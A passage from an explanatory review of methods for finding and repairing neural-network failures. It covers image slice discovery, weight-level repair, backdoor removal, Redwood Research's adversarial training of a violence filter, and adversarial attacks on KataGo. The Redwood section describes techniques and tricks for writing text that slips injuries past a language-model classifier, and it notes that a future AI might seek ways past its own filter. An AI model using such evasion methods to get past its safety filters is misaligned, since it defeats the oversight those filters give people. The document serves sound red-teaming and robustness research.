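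For each group, the students described the kind of picture they thought the network did badly on. Johnson and colleagues then collected pictures matching each description and ran the network on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the network's usual accuracy for that object.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Pictures that matched the description, out of 20 |
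|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. Slice discovery can evidently help, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino were wrong. A developer who acted on a wrong description would collect pictures the network did not need.

A description that fits its group well is no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of a group's 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods favour pictures the network got wrong. Suppose a network misses 20% of all giraffes, and also 20% of giraffes beside trees. In 200 pictures of giraffes beside trees, it misses 40. A method that looks for similar mistakes could return 20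 of these pictures, including 16 that the network got wrong. "Giraffes beside trees" would describe all 20, but the network is no worse at recognising giraffes beside trees than other giraffes.

People also interpret the same group differently. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three gave different descriptions for 30% of the groups.

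Johnson and colleagues could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions, because they found fewer than 15 matching pictures for each of the others. This is a problem for rare slices, which may be the ones a developer most needs to find. Even 15 pictures give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so some individual verdicts in the study are probably wrong. With 100 pictures, the standard error falls to 5 points, which is a more reasonable basis for deciding what to repair.

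### Letting a person steer the search

Domino can only find slices that appear in the developer's labelled pictures. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that instead lets a person search LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion pictures with text. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve matching pictures and runs the classifier on them. The user then marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.

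AdaVision then looks for more pictures like the failures. It combines the embeddings of up to three marked pictures, preferably failures, into one embedding a, and blends this with the embedding t of the topic's text:

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] · a + [sin(λα) / sin α] · t

Here α is the angle between a and t, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The search follows the words when λ is near 1 and the pictures when it is near 0. After each round, a small classifier learns from the user's marks and moves likely failures to the top of the list. The language model GPT-3 suggests new topics based on those that have already produced many failures.

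In a study, 40 participants each spent 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same time with a version that searched only by the topic's words. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve participants found at least two separate weak topics with AdaVision, while only one did with the simpler version. Participants discovered, for example, that a commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and that a strong classifier tended to label pictures containing a kitchen countertop as "microwave".

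Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino on six objects, including bananas and brooms. They used ImageNet, a large collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, and two classifiers, the strong ViT-H/14 and the weaker ResNet-50. For each topic they collected 50 new pictures that fitted its description.

| Pictures tested | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
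| Ordinary pictures of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation pictures | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino topics, two ways of writing captions | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's topics were hardly worse than the ImageNet average, and these figures exclude captions that made no sense or did not mention the object, which made up 61.6% of the captions written one way and 33.3% of those written the other way. This does not necessarily contradict the 73% that Johnson and colleagues found, because the conditions were very different. Their students wrote the descriptions themselves, and their network made many mistakes. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per category, so a failure rate of 11.5% leaves about six mistakes per category, from which Domino had to propose five topics.

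AdaVision's topics have a higher failure rate, but how much they matter in use also depends on how common such pictures are. If a topic with a 28.5% failure rate makes up one picture in 100,000, it adds about three failures per million pictures. The developer needs records of real use to estimate that share, because the web search only shows that such pictures exist.

### Fine-tuning on the failures people found

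Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little further on a small set of examples. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 pictures, 20 from each of the 30 AdaVision topics. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six objects.

| Accuracy on | Before | After ordinary pictures | After AdaVision pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the 30 topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
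| New pictures of the 30 topics, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 19 control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all categories | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The same six objects in five unusual collections | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

The repair generalised well within the topics, reducing the failure rate on new pictures from 27.4% to 8.8%. The network improved on pictures from Google, so it had not just adapted to one source.

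But ordinary pictures of the same objects, chosen without any search for failures, also produced more than half of the gain on the LAION-5B pictures (9.9 of 18.6 points). The remaining 8.7 points came from knowing where the network failed.

The original network often labelled a lemon next to tea as consommé, and a repaired network might avoid this mistake by never predicting "consommé". Gao and colleagues therefore tested the repaired network on control topics, which included pictures of consommé and other topics the repair could have damaged, and found no loss. The unchanged ImageNet score is weaker evidence that the repair did no damage, because an average stays the same if the repair causes as many errors as it fixes.

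Gao and colleagues ran a single round of repair on six objects, with a very large network. They warn that smaller networks may forget more of what they had learned. They did not repair the object detectors or captioning networks, because marking an output "failed" does not provide the correct box or caption to train on.

### Changing a few weights

Fine-tuning usually adjusts a large part of the network. Other repair methods search for the few weights that contribute most to a mistake and change only those. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, a tool that does this. It searches only the weights that lead into the final layer, where the network calculates a score for each label.

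Arachne ranks these weights by two measures. One is the gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the error. The other is the weight multiplied by the value that passes through it, which shows how much the weight contributes to the score. Arachne keeps a weight if no other candidate is better on both measures. In one network, Arachne typically chose five of the final layer's about 41,000 weights.

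It then searches for new values for those weights, using failures that it should fix and correct answers that it should keep. Each candidate set of values gets the score

(N_fixed + 1) / (L_fail + 1) + (N_kept + 1) / (L_correct + 1),

where N_fixed is the number of failures fixed and N_kept is the number of correct answers kept. L_fail and L_correct measure the remaining error on the two sets, so a candidate gets some credit for making a wrong answer less wrong. The search moves 100 candidates at once, each drawn towards the best values that it and the whole group have found so far.

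The choice of weights made a large difference to Arachne's success. When Sohn and colleagues had it select final-layer weights at random, it never fixed a failure. When it selected weights by its own method and had a single failure to fix, it succeeded in 20–63% of runs, depending on the network.

They also gave Arachne five pictures of cats that a network had labelled as dogs. The repair reduced this mistake by 27.5% on the training pictures and by 21.3% on pictures the network had not seen. The network also began to label some dogs as cats.

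Sohn and colleagues then compared Arachne with fine-tuning on the same five failures and 200 correctly labelled pictures. When the mistake was labelling birds as deer, fine-tuning fixed 75% of the five failures on average and Arachne fixed 44%. They counted a run as successful only if it fixed at least one failure and broke none of the 200 correct answers. Arachne succeeded in 80% of runs and fine-tuning in 20%. Fine-tuning also raised the network's overall accuracy, but this is less impressive because Sohn and colleagues had deliberately stopped the original training early.

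Arachne has an advantage if the developer needs to keep every existing correct answer, but the evidence is limited. The 200 correct answers it kept were for the same pictures its search used to choose the new weights, so they show little about the correct answers the search did not check.

NNrepair, which Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, describe, calculates the change with a constraint solver instead of searching for it. In a small example of theirs, a network gives an input scores of 5.91 for class 0 and 5.62 for class 1, and class 1 is correct. One unit with an output of 3.3 feeds into the score for class 1. If the repair adds δ to the weight between them, the right answer wins when

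5.62 + 3.3δ > 5.91, or δ > 0.088.

The repair must also keep earlier correct answers. For another input, the scores are 8 and 6, the same unit outputs 4, and class 0 is correct. Keeping that answer requires 6 + 4δ < 8, or δ < 0.5. Usman and colleagues raise the weight from 1.5 to 1.6, so δ is 0.1, which meets both conditions.

NNrepair can also repair a layer in the middle of the network, where there is no correct answer to aim for. It finds a pattern of active and inactive units that is common among correctly labelled pictures of a class, and changes weights until the failing picture produces that pattern too. It makes a separate repaired network for each class and combines them.

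Unlike the provable repairs for the aircraft networks, these changes come with no guarantee for pictures that the tool did not use.

### Why a repair can fix its own examples and miss the rest

Suppose a network labels some cats as dogs, and a developer repairs it by adding 0.15 to the weight between one unit and the cat score. The change raises the cat score by 0.15 times the unit's output. The table shows the cat score minus the dog score for four pictures, before and after the repair.

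| Picture | Before | Unit's output | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat used to make the repair | −0.2 | 2 | +0.1 | fixed |
| Second cat from the same slice | −0.5 | 2 | −0.2 | still wrong |
| Third cat from the same slice | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | still wrong |
| Dog | −0.2 | 2 | +0.1 | newly wrong |

The repair corrects the picture used to make it, but the network still misclassifies two other cats from the slice. A larger change to the weight would correct the second cat but would probably cause more dogs to be misclassified. No change to this weight can correct the third, because the unit is inactive for that picture. The network gets the third cat wrong for a different reason, even though a person might describe all three pictures as "cats in poor light".

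Five failures also provide very little information about how to change a network. The final layer alone can have tens of thousands of weights, so many different changes would correct all five pictures, and some of those changes would not help with any other picture. The five may also be unusual, since a search by similarity tends to find failures close to those it already has.

Developers can measure this by setting aside some of the slice's pictures before the repair. *Arachne Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, which describes a later version of the tool, reports that repairs corrected an average of 61.3% of the failures not used to make them, compared with 10.2% for a competing method. Even if a repaired network classifies 50 out of 50 new pictures from a slice correctly, its failure rate on that slice could still be 6%, by the rule of three.

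### Sixteen methods on the same networks

Researchers had tested most repair methods on different networks, and some had used test pictures to make the repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on five image collections, using separate pictures for repair and testing. Six of the methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, two repair particular layers and eight change selected neurons. The 16 included Arachne but not NNrepair.

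Their main measure, the repair rate, is the share of previously misclassified test pictures that the repaired network gets right. The formula they print divides by all test pictures, but they can't have calculated it that way, because one method has a repair rate above 70% on handwritten digits, where the original network misclassified only 2.1% of the pictures.

Because the repairs never used the test pictures, the repair rate shows how well they generalise. It averaged 14.82% for methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network, 7.32% for those that change selected neurons and 5.99% for those that repair layers. These averages are only a rough guide because many methods did not work on every network. REASSURE, one of the provable methods from the aircraft section, could not be adapted to three of the five networks.

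The results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, show the size of the side effects. The original network got 689 of the 5,000 test pictures wrong. The table converts the published percentages for eight of the methods into numbers of pictures. The number of pictures that Apricot fixed is calculated from its change in accuracy.

| Method | What it does | Failures fixed | Correct answers broken |
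|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | Moves weights towards those of networks trained on parts of the data | 254 | 269 |
| I-REPAIR | Trains selected weights further | 135 | 368 |
| INNER | Makes the internal features of failures resemble normal ones | 61 | 68 |
| NeuRecover | Uses earlier versions of the network from its training | 47 | 69 |
| Arachne | Searches for new values of selected weights | 37 | 38 |
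| CARE | Selects neurons by their causal effect, then searches | 8 | 18 |
| VERE | Uses formal verification to guide the repair | 4 | 3 |
| GenMuNN | Makes random changes and keeps the best | 0 | 0 |

Only VERE fixed more pictures than it broke, by about one picture. Accuracy hardly changed after Arachne's repair, but about 75 pictures had switched between right and wrong, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice. Editable Training is a more extreme case. It fixed 36.49% of failures, as You and colleagues report, and made about 12.4% of all test pictures newly wrong. These figures are consistent with a network that began with about a third of the pictures wrong, in which case the repairs and the new errors almost cancel out.

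Apricot did better on handwritten digits, where it fixed more than 70% of about 105 failures and broke only about 20 correct answers, though it took almost 14 hours. FSGMix, which fine-tunes the network on altered training pictures, slightly raised accuracy on all five networks. But of the 63 combinations of method and network that worked, only 11 fixed more than 5% of failures without lowering accuracy. Ten of those 11 used methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network.

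Most methods did worse on larger networks. Apricot's repair rate fell to 2.62% on a harder dataset, and the method reduced accuracy by more than 10% on ImageNet. Arachne fixed only 0.34% of failures on ImageNet.

This is much less than the 61.3% reported for the later version of Arachne, but that version targeted specific mistakes, such as one label confused with another, while You and colleagues tested each method on mistakes of every kind at once. Their results may therefore be too pessimistic for a developer who has found one slice. Still, they are good evidence that changing a few weights rarely fixes an assortment of failures, and that fine-tuning is a sensible first choice for large networks.

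The repairs also affected robustness and fairness. HUDD, which retrains on representative failures, improved accuracy on most of the five networks but made all of them easier to fool with adversarial pictures. On a dataset of faces, a method that repairs layers worsened a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44%, while INNER improved it by 34%.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping the original network and averaging its confidence with the repaired network's. In an example with the face network, this reduced the number of new errors and kept accuracy fairly high, but it requires running both networks on every picture.

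Repair tools also need to be compared with simple alternatives. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) studied a different problem, faulty training settings such as a badly chosen learning rate. They found that trying settings at random often worked better than the most advanced repair tool from software engineering.

### Failures that share an internal cause

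Repairs to a few weights work better when all the failures have the same cause inside the network. A backdoor is the clearest example. An attacker adds pictures with a small mark to the training data and gives them all the same label, so the network learns to give that label to any picture with the mark, whatever else the picture shows. NNrepair raised accuracy by as much as 45.56 percentage points on pictures from such an attack, but by 0.20 points on ordinary pictures.

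SHARPEN, introduced in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also concentrates on failures of this kind. It chooses neurons using Shapley values, an idea from game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to a team's result, over every order in which the team could assemble. Calculating this exactly for a network would take far too long, so SHARPEN uses an approximation that needs only one backward pass through the network.

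For a backdoor, SHARPEN compares the faulty network with a clean one on the same marked picture. If s(j) is the approximate Shapley value of neuron j, its suspicion score is

C(j) = |s_faulty(j) − s_clean(j)|.

SHARPEN first finds the layers with the largest average difference and then the most suspicious neurons within them. To choose new values for the weights, it draws many candidates at random, keeps the best and uses them to decide where to draw the next ones. It also learns which weights should change together. Sun and colleagues say the search algorithm in the first version of Arachne handles this poorly.

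On a score that combines repair with preserved accuracy, SHARPEN did up to 10.56% better than INNER at removing backdoors and up to 5.78% better than CARE on adversarial pictures. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2%. That may be acceptable for removing a backdoor, but a drop of two percentage points means 200 more mistakes in every 10,000 pictures. In the backdoor example, SHARPEN also needs a clean network for comparison, and a developer who has one may be able to use it instead of repairing the faulty one. Sun and colleagues did not test SHARPEN on ordinary misclassification.

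Before repairing an ordinary slice, a developer can check whether its failures share a cause by selecting suspicious weights several times, each time from a different sample of the known failures. Sohn and colleagues report results of this kind from 30 runs on one network. When every failure was a cat labelled as a dog, they selected 86 different weights in total, many of them repeatedly. When the failures were a random mixture, they selected 145, with much less overlap between runs. If the weights selected for a slice overlap as little as those for the random mixture, the slice probably contains several different problems, and fine-tuning on many varied examples is a better choice than changing a few weights.

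## People searching for violent sentences that a filter misses

Each person who tried AdaVision searched for well under an hour. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI alignment laboratory, paid people to look for one kind of failure over several months and trained a network on what they found. Ziegler and colleagues, who ran the project, hoped to make the failure so rare that they could no longer find it.

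Their system continues fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, a language model proposes a fourth. A second network, the classifier, reads all four and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that a character gets injured in the new sentence. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and draws another, up to 100 times. A failure is a sentence in which someone gets injured but which the classifier lets through.

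Under the core rule, human labellers counted any new injury to a living person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, on the most natural reading of the text. They also counted illness, death, and sentences revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. More than 100 people labelled text for the project, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels.

The four sentences together can be up to 256 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that allows about 10¹²⁰³ different texts. The team could not check them all or prove the classifier correct, so it relied on sampling and on people trying to fool the classifier.

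### Three sources of difficult examples

The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, each a three-sentence prompt and a one-sentence completion. About 10% of the completions were injurious. This is a higher share than in ordinary fan fiction because the team had searched for violent passages, for example by looking for "sliced" near a weapon but not near food such as bread.

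The team then attacked the classifier in three ways and added the results to its training data.

| Source | Labelled examples | Share injurious | Injurious examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | about 690 |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | about 2,630 |
| Rewritten with a tool | 4,904 | 62% | about 3,040 |

For the handwritten examples, contractors typed a prompt and a completion into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit the text once the score fell below 0.05, if they believed the completion was injurious. Other people then labelled it. Fewer than half of the examples passed this second check, often because the writers had gone too far in hiding the injury.

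The team used the language model GPT-3 to paraphrase the handwritten examples with different names and details. They kept sampling until the classifier had accepted five to ten versions of each, then sent those to the labellers. Only about one in five was injurious, but checking a sentence is much quicker than inventing one. At 30 seconds per label, each injurious paraphrase took about two and a half minutes of human time. The method's weakness is that a paraphrase usually hides the injury in the same way as the original.

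In the third round, contractors started from an existing violent passage and changed it until the score dropped. They could click on any word to see a menu of plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The page also highlighted the words that probably mattered most. If eᵢ is the embedding of token i and ĉ is the classifier's score, the strength of the highlighting depended on

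sᵢ = ‖∂ĉ / ∂eᵢ‖,

which is large if a small change in the embedding would change the score a lot.

Ziegler and colleagues give a minute-by-minute record of one attack. The original text, in which a character searches rubble through binoculars and expects to find over a hundred bodies, scored 0.67. After eight minutes and several suggested replacements, including "rifle" for "binoculars", the score had fallen to 0.27. Twice the attacker reworded the end of the completion by hand, which raised the score, and then used more suggested words to lower it again. After 23 minutes the score reached 0.002. By then the prose had become strange, with the character tearing around a maze "like a hundred mummified rotting bodies".

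### Rejecting anything doubtful

A contractor could submit an example with a score of 0.05, but the finished system accepted a sentence only if its score was below about 0.002.

To choose this threshold, the team asked people which of two completions was better, and looked for the strictest threshold at which filtering barely affected quality. If filtering made no difference, raters would prefer the filtered completion 50% of the time. The team required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this rate to stay above 48%. In the final test, the rate was between 49.2% and 49.6% for the four classifiers.

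This worked even though the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless completions, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways and the system can try another one. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that he would expect such a strict threshold to hurt performance more on a task with less freedom. If only one answer is right and the filter rejects it, generating another answer doesn't help.

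### Results on ordinary stories

To measure the failure rate, the team collected 100,033 new examples without favouring violent ones. About 2.4% of the completions, or 2,447, were injurious. The table shows how many of these each classifier missed and the estimated failure rate of the whole system.

| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Failures per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
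| Ordinary stories only | 2 | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
| Plus handwritten examples | 3 | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

The first classifier, which used ordinary training and a strict threshold but no adversarial training, reduced the rate of injuries from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, a factor of roughly 800. The differences between the four classifiers are much too small to show whether adversarial training helped or did harm on ordinary stories.

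The last column needs a correction because the system draws again after every rejection. Suppose half of all prompts are calm and the classifier accepts 90% of their completions, none of them injurious. The other half are violent scenes, where it accepts 10% of completions, and one in every 1,000 completions drawn is an injury it misses. The system eventually returns one completion for each prompt. In violent scenes, 1% of the returned completions are injurious (0.001 / 0.1), so the overall failure rate is 0.5%. But in a test set with one draw per prompt, only 0.1% of the accepted completions are injurious, because so few come from violent scenes. Ziegler and colleagues therefore estimated the acceptance rate a(x) for each prompt x and weighted its example by 1/a(x). They warn that their intervals are probably still too narrow, because a single missed failure with a large weight could raise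 the estimate substantially.

The classifiers missed four different sentences between them, but only one was a clear miss, a completion implying that a character called Alex had died. The first three classifiers missed it and the final one caught it. But the final classifier also missed a sentence that the first three had caught, in which someone says that another character "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean he was hurt or just drunk. So the number of misses stayed at two, although both of the final classifier's misses were debatable.

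Quality and the rate of false alarms hardly changed, even though adversarial examples had replaced about 11% of the ordinary training data. The system found no acceptable completion in 100 attempts for only 13 of 5,000 prompts, up from 4.

The team would need a far larger test to have a good chance of detecting that adversarial training had halved the failure rate. The samples would have to be large enough for the first classifier to fail about 45 times, which means around 1.5 million filtered sentences from each of the two classifiers. At 30 seconds per sentence, labelling them all would take some 25,000 hours.

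### Results against people trying to fool it

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long contractors took to find a failure. Each day, they gave each contractor a randomly chosen classifier without saying which one it was. The published averages, with 95% intervals, are as follows.

| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
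| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed for either kind of attack. The tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast against the first classifier and 1.7 times as fast against the final one. The team later rounded this to twice as fast.

An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger benefit from the tool. In an informal trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in three and a half hours without it. Ziegler and colleagues described this as a factor of ten. But the average without the tool is based on a single success, so it is very uncertain. If successes are treated as random events, the 95% range for the contractor's true average runs from about 38 minutes to more than 100 hours. The later measurement is more reliable because it used more contractors and more data.

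The repair generalised to some extent. The final classifier caught most of the rewrites that contractors had made to fool the earlier classifiers. Rewrites that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that most of its remaining failures were left over from before the repair rather than introduced by it.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten rewrites against each classifier without knowing which classifier they came from, and those against later classifiers described less severe or less certain injuries on average. In the worst example against the first classifier, a character loses his only hand, while in the worst against the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father there, which implies that he has died. Forty ratings by one person are only rough evidence, and there is a less encouraging explanation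 for the trend.

### Why the team lowered its opinion of the results

Ziegler described the results to Filan as "a little bit disappointing", and the team later said that its original announcement had been too positive. The team had fallen well short of building a system in which it could find no failures.

After the paper came out, another member of the team used the tool to build a new failure in about 40 minutes. The completion begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and then the dying man recommends patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. The final classifier missed this explicit death and gave the completion a score of 0.001, low enough to pass. One of the researchers had previously found a nearly identical failure in about an hour, with an exploding heart and a list of military equipment. The two prompts are almost the same, so the failures may belong to one cluster.

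The contractors had rarely found anything so blatant. They had been told to make the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury vague. Pairs of labellers disagreed on about 0.4% of the ordinary test examples and about 10% of the adversarial ones. By mistake, the labellers had no "unsure" option when they judged the test examples, so they labelled some borderline cases as injuries. The instructions could also explain why the later failures looked milder. When a classifier is harder to fool, contractors may write more borderline examples, whether or not clear failures have become rarer.

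The definition of injury made the problem worse. Ziegler told Filan that it was too broad and that he would have preferred two definitions, a strict one for the failures that must never happen and a wider one for training, with a safety margin between them. A sentence hinting that somebody's father died long ago could then still be a training example, but letting it through would not count as a catastrophe.

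Contractors also repeated themselves. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of them, reports that euphemisms and double negatives failed at first, but that its workers then found several tricks that worked. One was to write that a character must press a button in time to stop a crate from crushing her legs, and then say only that time ran out. Another was to describe blood in poetic language. The workers then explored variations of these tricks, which produces many examples quickly but leaves other parts of the failure set unexplored.

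The team retrained the classifier only once while it was collecting tool-assisted rewrites, so a trick that worked could keep working for a long time. If the team had collected the rewrites in many small batches and retrained the classifier after each one, contractors would have had to keep finding new tricks. This seems practical, since each training run took 12 hours on a single graphics processor and could have run overnight.

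The classifier was also fairly small, with 304 million weights, and it had not learned the adversarial examples well. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held out for validation, most of which were injurious. The strict threshold, which rejects even a score of 0.01, caught some of these.

The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Rewriting a passage word by word tends to produce odd phrases, like those about the mummified bodies. A network can lower its error on such examples by treating odd phrases as a sign of injury, without getting any better at recognising injuries.

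The attack without the tool partly tests whether the classifier learned only the tool's style. If it had, fooling it by hand should have taken about as long as before, but the average time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. However, the training data also contained handwritten examples, so the classifier may have learned their style too. A better test would use an attack unlike anything in the training data. It would also include harmless passages with equally odd wording, which a classifier that had learned only the style would reject.

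### What it costs to find one failure

The system produces three failures per 100,000 outputs, so a labeller using ordinary sampling has to read about 33,000 filtered sentences to find one. At 30 seconds per sentence, this takes about 280 hours. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes, which is about 1,300 times faster.

The 30 seconds are an assumption, but the team's own estimates imply nearly the same figure. The team put the cost of labelling 30,000 outputs at about $10,000, or 33 cents each, and the cost of 13 minutes with the tool at about $8. At $8 for 13 minutes, 33 cents pays for about 32 seconds of work.

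Most of the time saved comes from letting people write failures deliberately. Contractors without the tool needed 20 minutes, which is already more than 800 times faster than random sampling. The tool reduced that time by a third.

The two methods find different failures. A random sample contains sentences that the system produces, but contractors could write completions that the language model would almost never generate. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly because it was easier and partly because a future AI system might deliberately look for ways past its own filter. A developer worried only about ordinary use may care more about one failure from the random sample than about dozens of elaborate ones written by contractors.

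Finding enough failures for training also costs much more than finding one. The third round had about 3,040 injurious rewrites. The team reported spending 13 to 22 minutes on each while collecting them, so they would have taken between 660 and 1,100 hours, or about $25,000 to $40,000 at the same hourly rate.

### Other ways to direct people's effort

Researchers had been paying people to find models' mistakes for years before this project. They often called these mistakes "unknown unknowns", which here means inputs that a model gets wrong with high confidence, even if the kind of failure is familiar. The injuries that Redwood's contractors hid were unknown unknowns because the classifier gave them scores close to zero.

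*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, turns the search into a contest. Workers submit inputs they expect a model to get wrong, and the reward grows with the size of the model's error. Unlike a search through the model's training data, the contest can find cases that are missing from that data. According to a summary by the NYU Center for Data Science, people are much better than machine learning systems at judging where a dataset has gaps.

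Redwood's contractors often returned to the same few tricks, which suggests some caution about that advantage. Redwood's experience also shows a risk in paying for the size of the error. If the classifier gives a text a score of 0.001, the error is almost the same size whether the text describes a fatal explosion or hints at an old injury. A contest that paid only for the size of the error would give workers no reason to prefer the explosion. The Redwood team later thought it should have rewarded contractors for making the injury as blatant as possible. A simple way to do this is to pay more for worse injuries, as long as the score is below a fixed limit.

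*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes an algorithm that sorts existing inputs into groups, has a person check examples from them, and uses the results to choose which group to check next. For example, if ten checks in one group reveal three confident errors and ten in another reveal none, the next checks should mostly go to the first group. The algorithm should still try the other groups occasionally in case one of them is worse.

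This method suits failures that are fairly common and have a shared cause, such as a gap in the training data. It would have been slow for Redwood's problem. Even in a group where failures were 100 times as common as average, a labeller would need to check about 330 sentences to find one, which would take almost three hours, compared with 13 minutes using the tool. But every failure found this way would be a sentence that the system had produced.

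A third method combines the two. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes how a program can summarise a model's confident predictions as simple rules, which workers then try to contradict. A rule for the violence classifier might be that a completion is safe if it mentions no weapon, body part or pain. A worker who saw this rule might think of the crate and the timer. Such rules could also have reduced the repetition, because the team could have given each contractor a different one. The method depends on a few words being enough to describe what the model does, which is less likely for a network that processes whole passages.

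Large collections of examples written to fool language models already existed. Ziegler and colleagues mention several, including Adversarial NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They also compare their repeated rounds with a study by Wallace and colleagues in which people wrote such examples over many rounds. In most of this earlier work, unaided people could still fool the models easily. Redwood's contractors began to struggle after the first rounds of training, so the team built the tool.

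The choice of people may matter as much as the method. Surge AI found that its best workers were patient, had creative writing experience, and knew enough about AI to understand the goal. The Redwood researchers found blatant failures with the same tool as the contractors, and attributed this partly to their different strategies. All this evidence is informal. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for a workshop on people who test AI systems by attacking them, notes that hardly any research has examined how testers are selected, what they tend to overlook, or how reading harmful material affects them.

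### When human search keeps up and when it stalls

A developer can find more failures by paying more people, but each round of successful training makes the next failure more expensive to find. Suppose every 3,000 new failures double the time needed to find another, starting from 13 minutes. This is only an illustration, because Redwood's doubling also depended on the handwritten examples and paraphrases, and later rounds might need more or fewer failures to double the time again.

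| Round | Time to find one failure | Time to find 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 minutes | 650 hours |
| 5 | about 3.5 hours | 10,400 hours |
| 10 | about 4.6 days, day and night | 333,000 hours |

By the tenth round, the search would take more than 160 people a full year, and the classifier would be only about 500 times harder to fool than at the start. A company could afford the early rounds for an important product, but hiring alone would not get it much further. To continue, it would need to improve the network more with each failure or find more failures per hour of human work.

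How much a network learns from a given number of failures depends on the network and on how varied the failures are. Ziegler expected larger networks to learn much more from the same number. Frequent retraining should also help by making the failures more varied, since a network probably learns more from a hundred failures that rely on different tricks than from a hundred versions of one trick.

The second depends on how much of the work people have to do. Writing a failure with the tool took at least 13 minutes, and judging one takes perhaps 30 seconds, so a person can judge about 26 candidates in the time it takes to write one. A program that proposes candidates therefore saves human time if more than about one in 26 is a real failure. About one in five of GPT-3's paraphrases was, but they mostly repeated ideas that people had already had. The team also tried to train a language model to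 invent new failures, but it kept producing very similar texts, many of them harmless sentences that one of the classifiers had wrongly flagged.

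## Go programs that keep losing to the same kind of attack

Redwood's search was slow because people had to write and judge the failures. In the board game Go, software can do both, because one program can look for ways to beat another and the rules determine who has won. The failure also has a name, and a beginner can learn to recognise it, but it came back after each of the three repairs that researchers tested.

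### A group that loops back on itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one.

A cyclic group forms a closed loop around some of the opponent's stones. When Black starts to surround a white loop from outside, White can usually save it by capturing the few black stones inside first. Strong Go programs often leave the loop undefended until it is too late to save, and losing such a large group usually loses the game.

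KataGo is an openly available Go program whose neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, it also looks ahead through possible continuations, and the amount of look-ahead is measured in visits. KataGo plays better than any human at a little over 100 visits per move. It learned by playing against itself. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can check them all.

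### How a weak player learned to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict the reply to a move, but had no access to the weights. It trained first against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

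It is easy to check whether a Go program lost a game, but losing to a better player would not reveal a particular weakness. The team therefore checked that the attacker was bad at Go. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and an author who was new to the game beat it.

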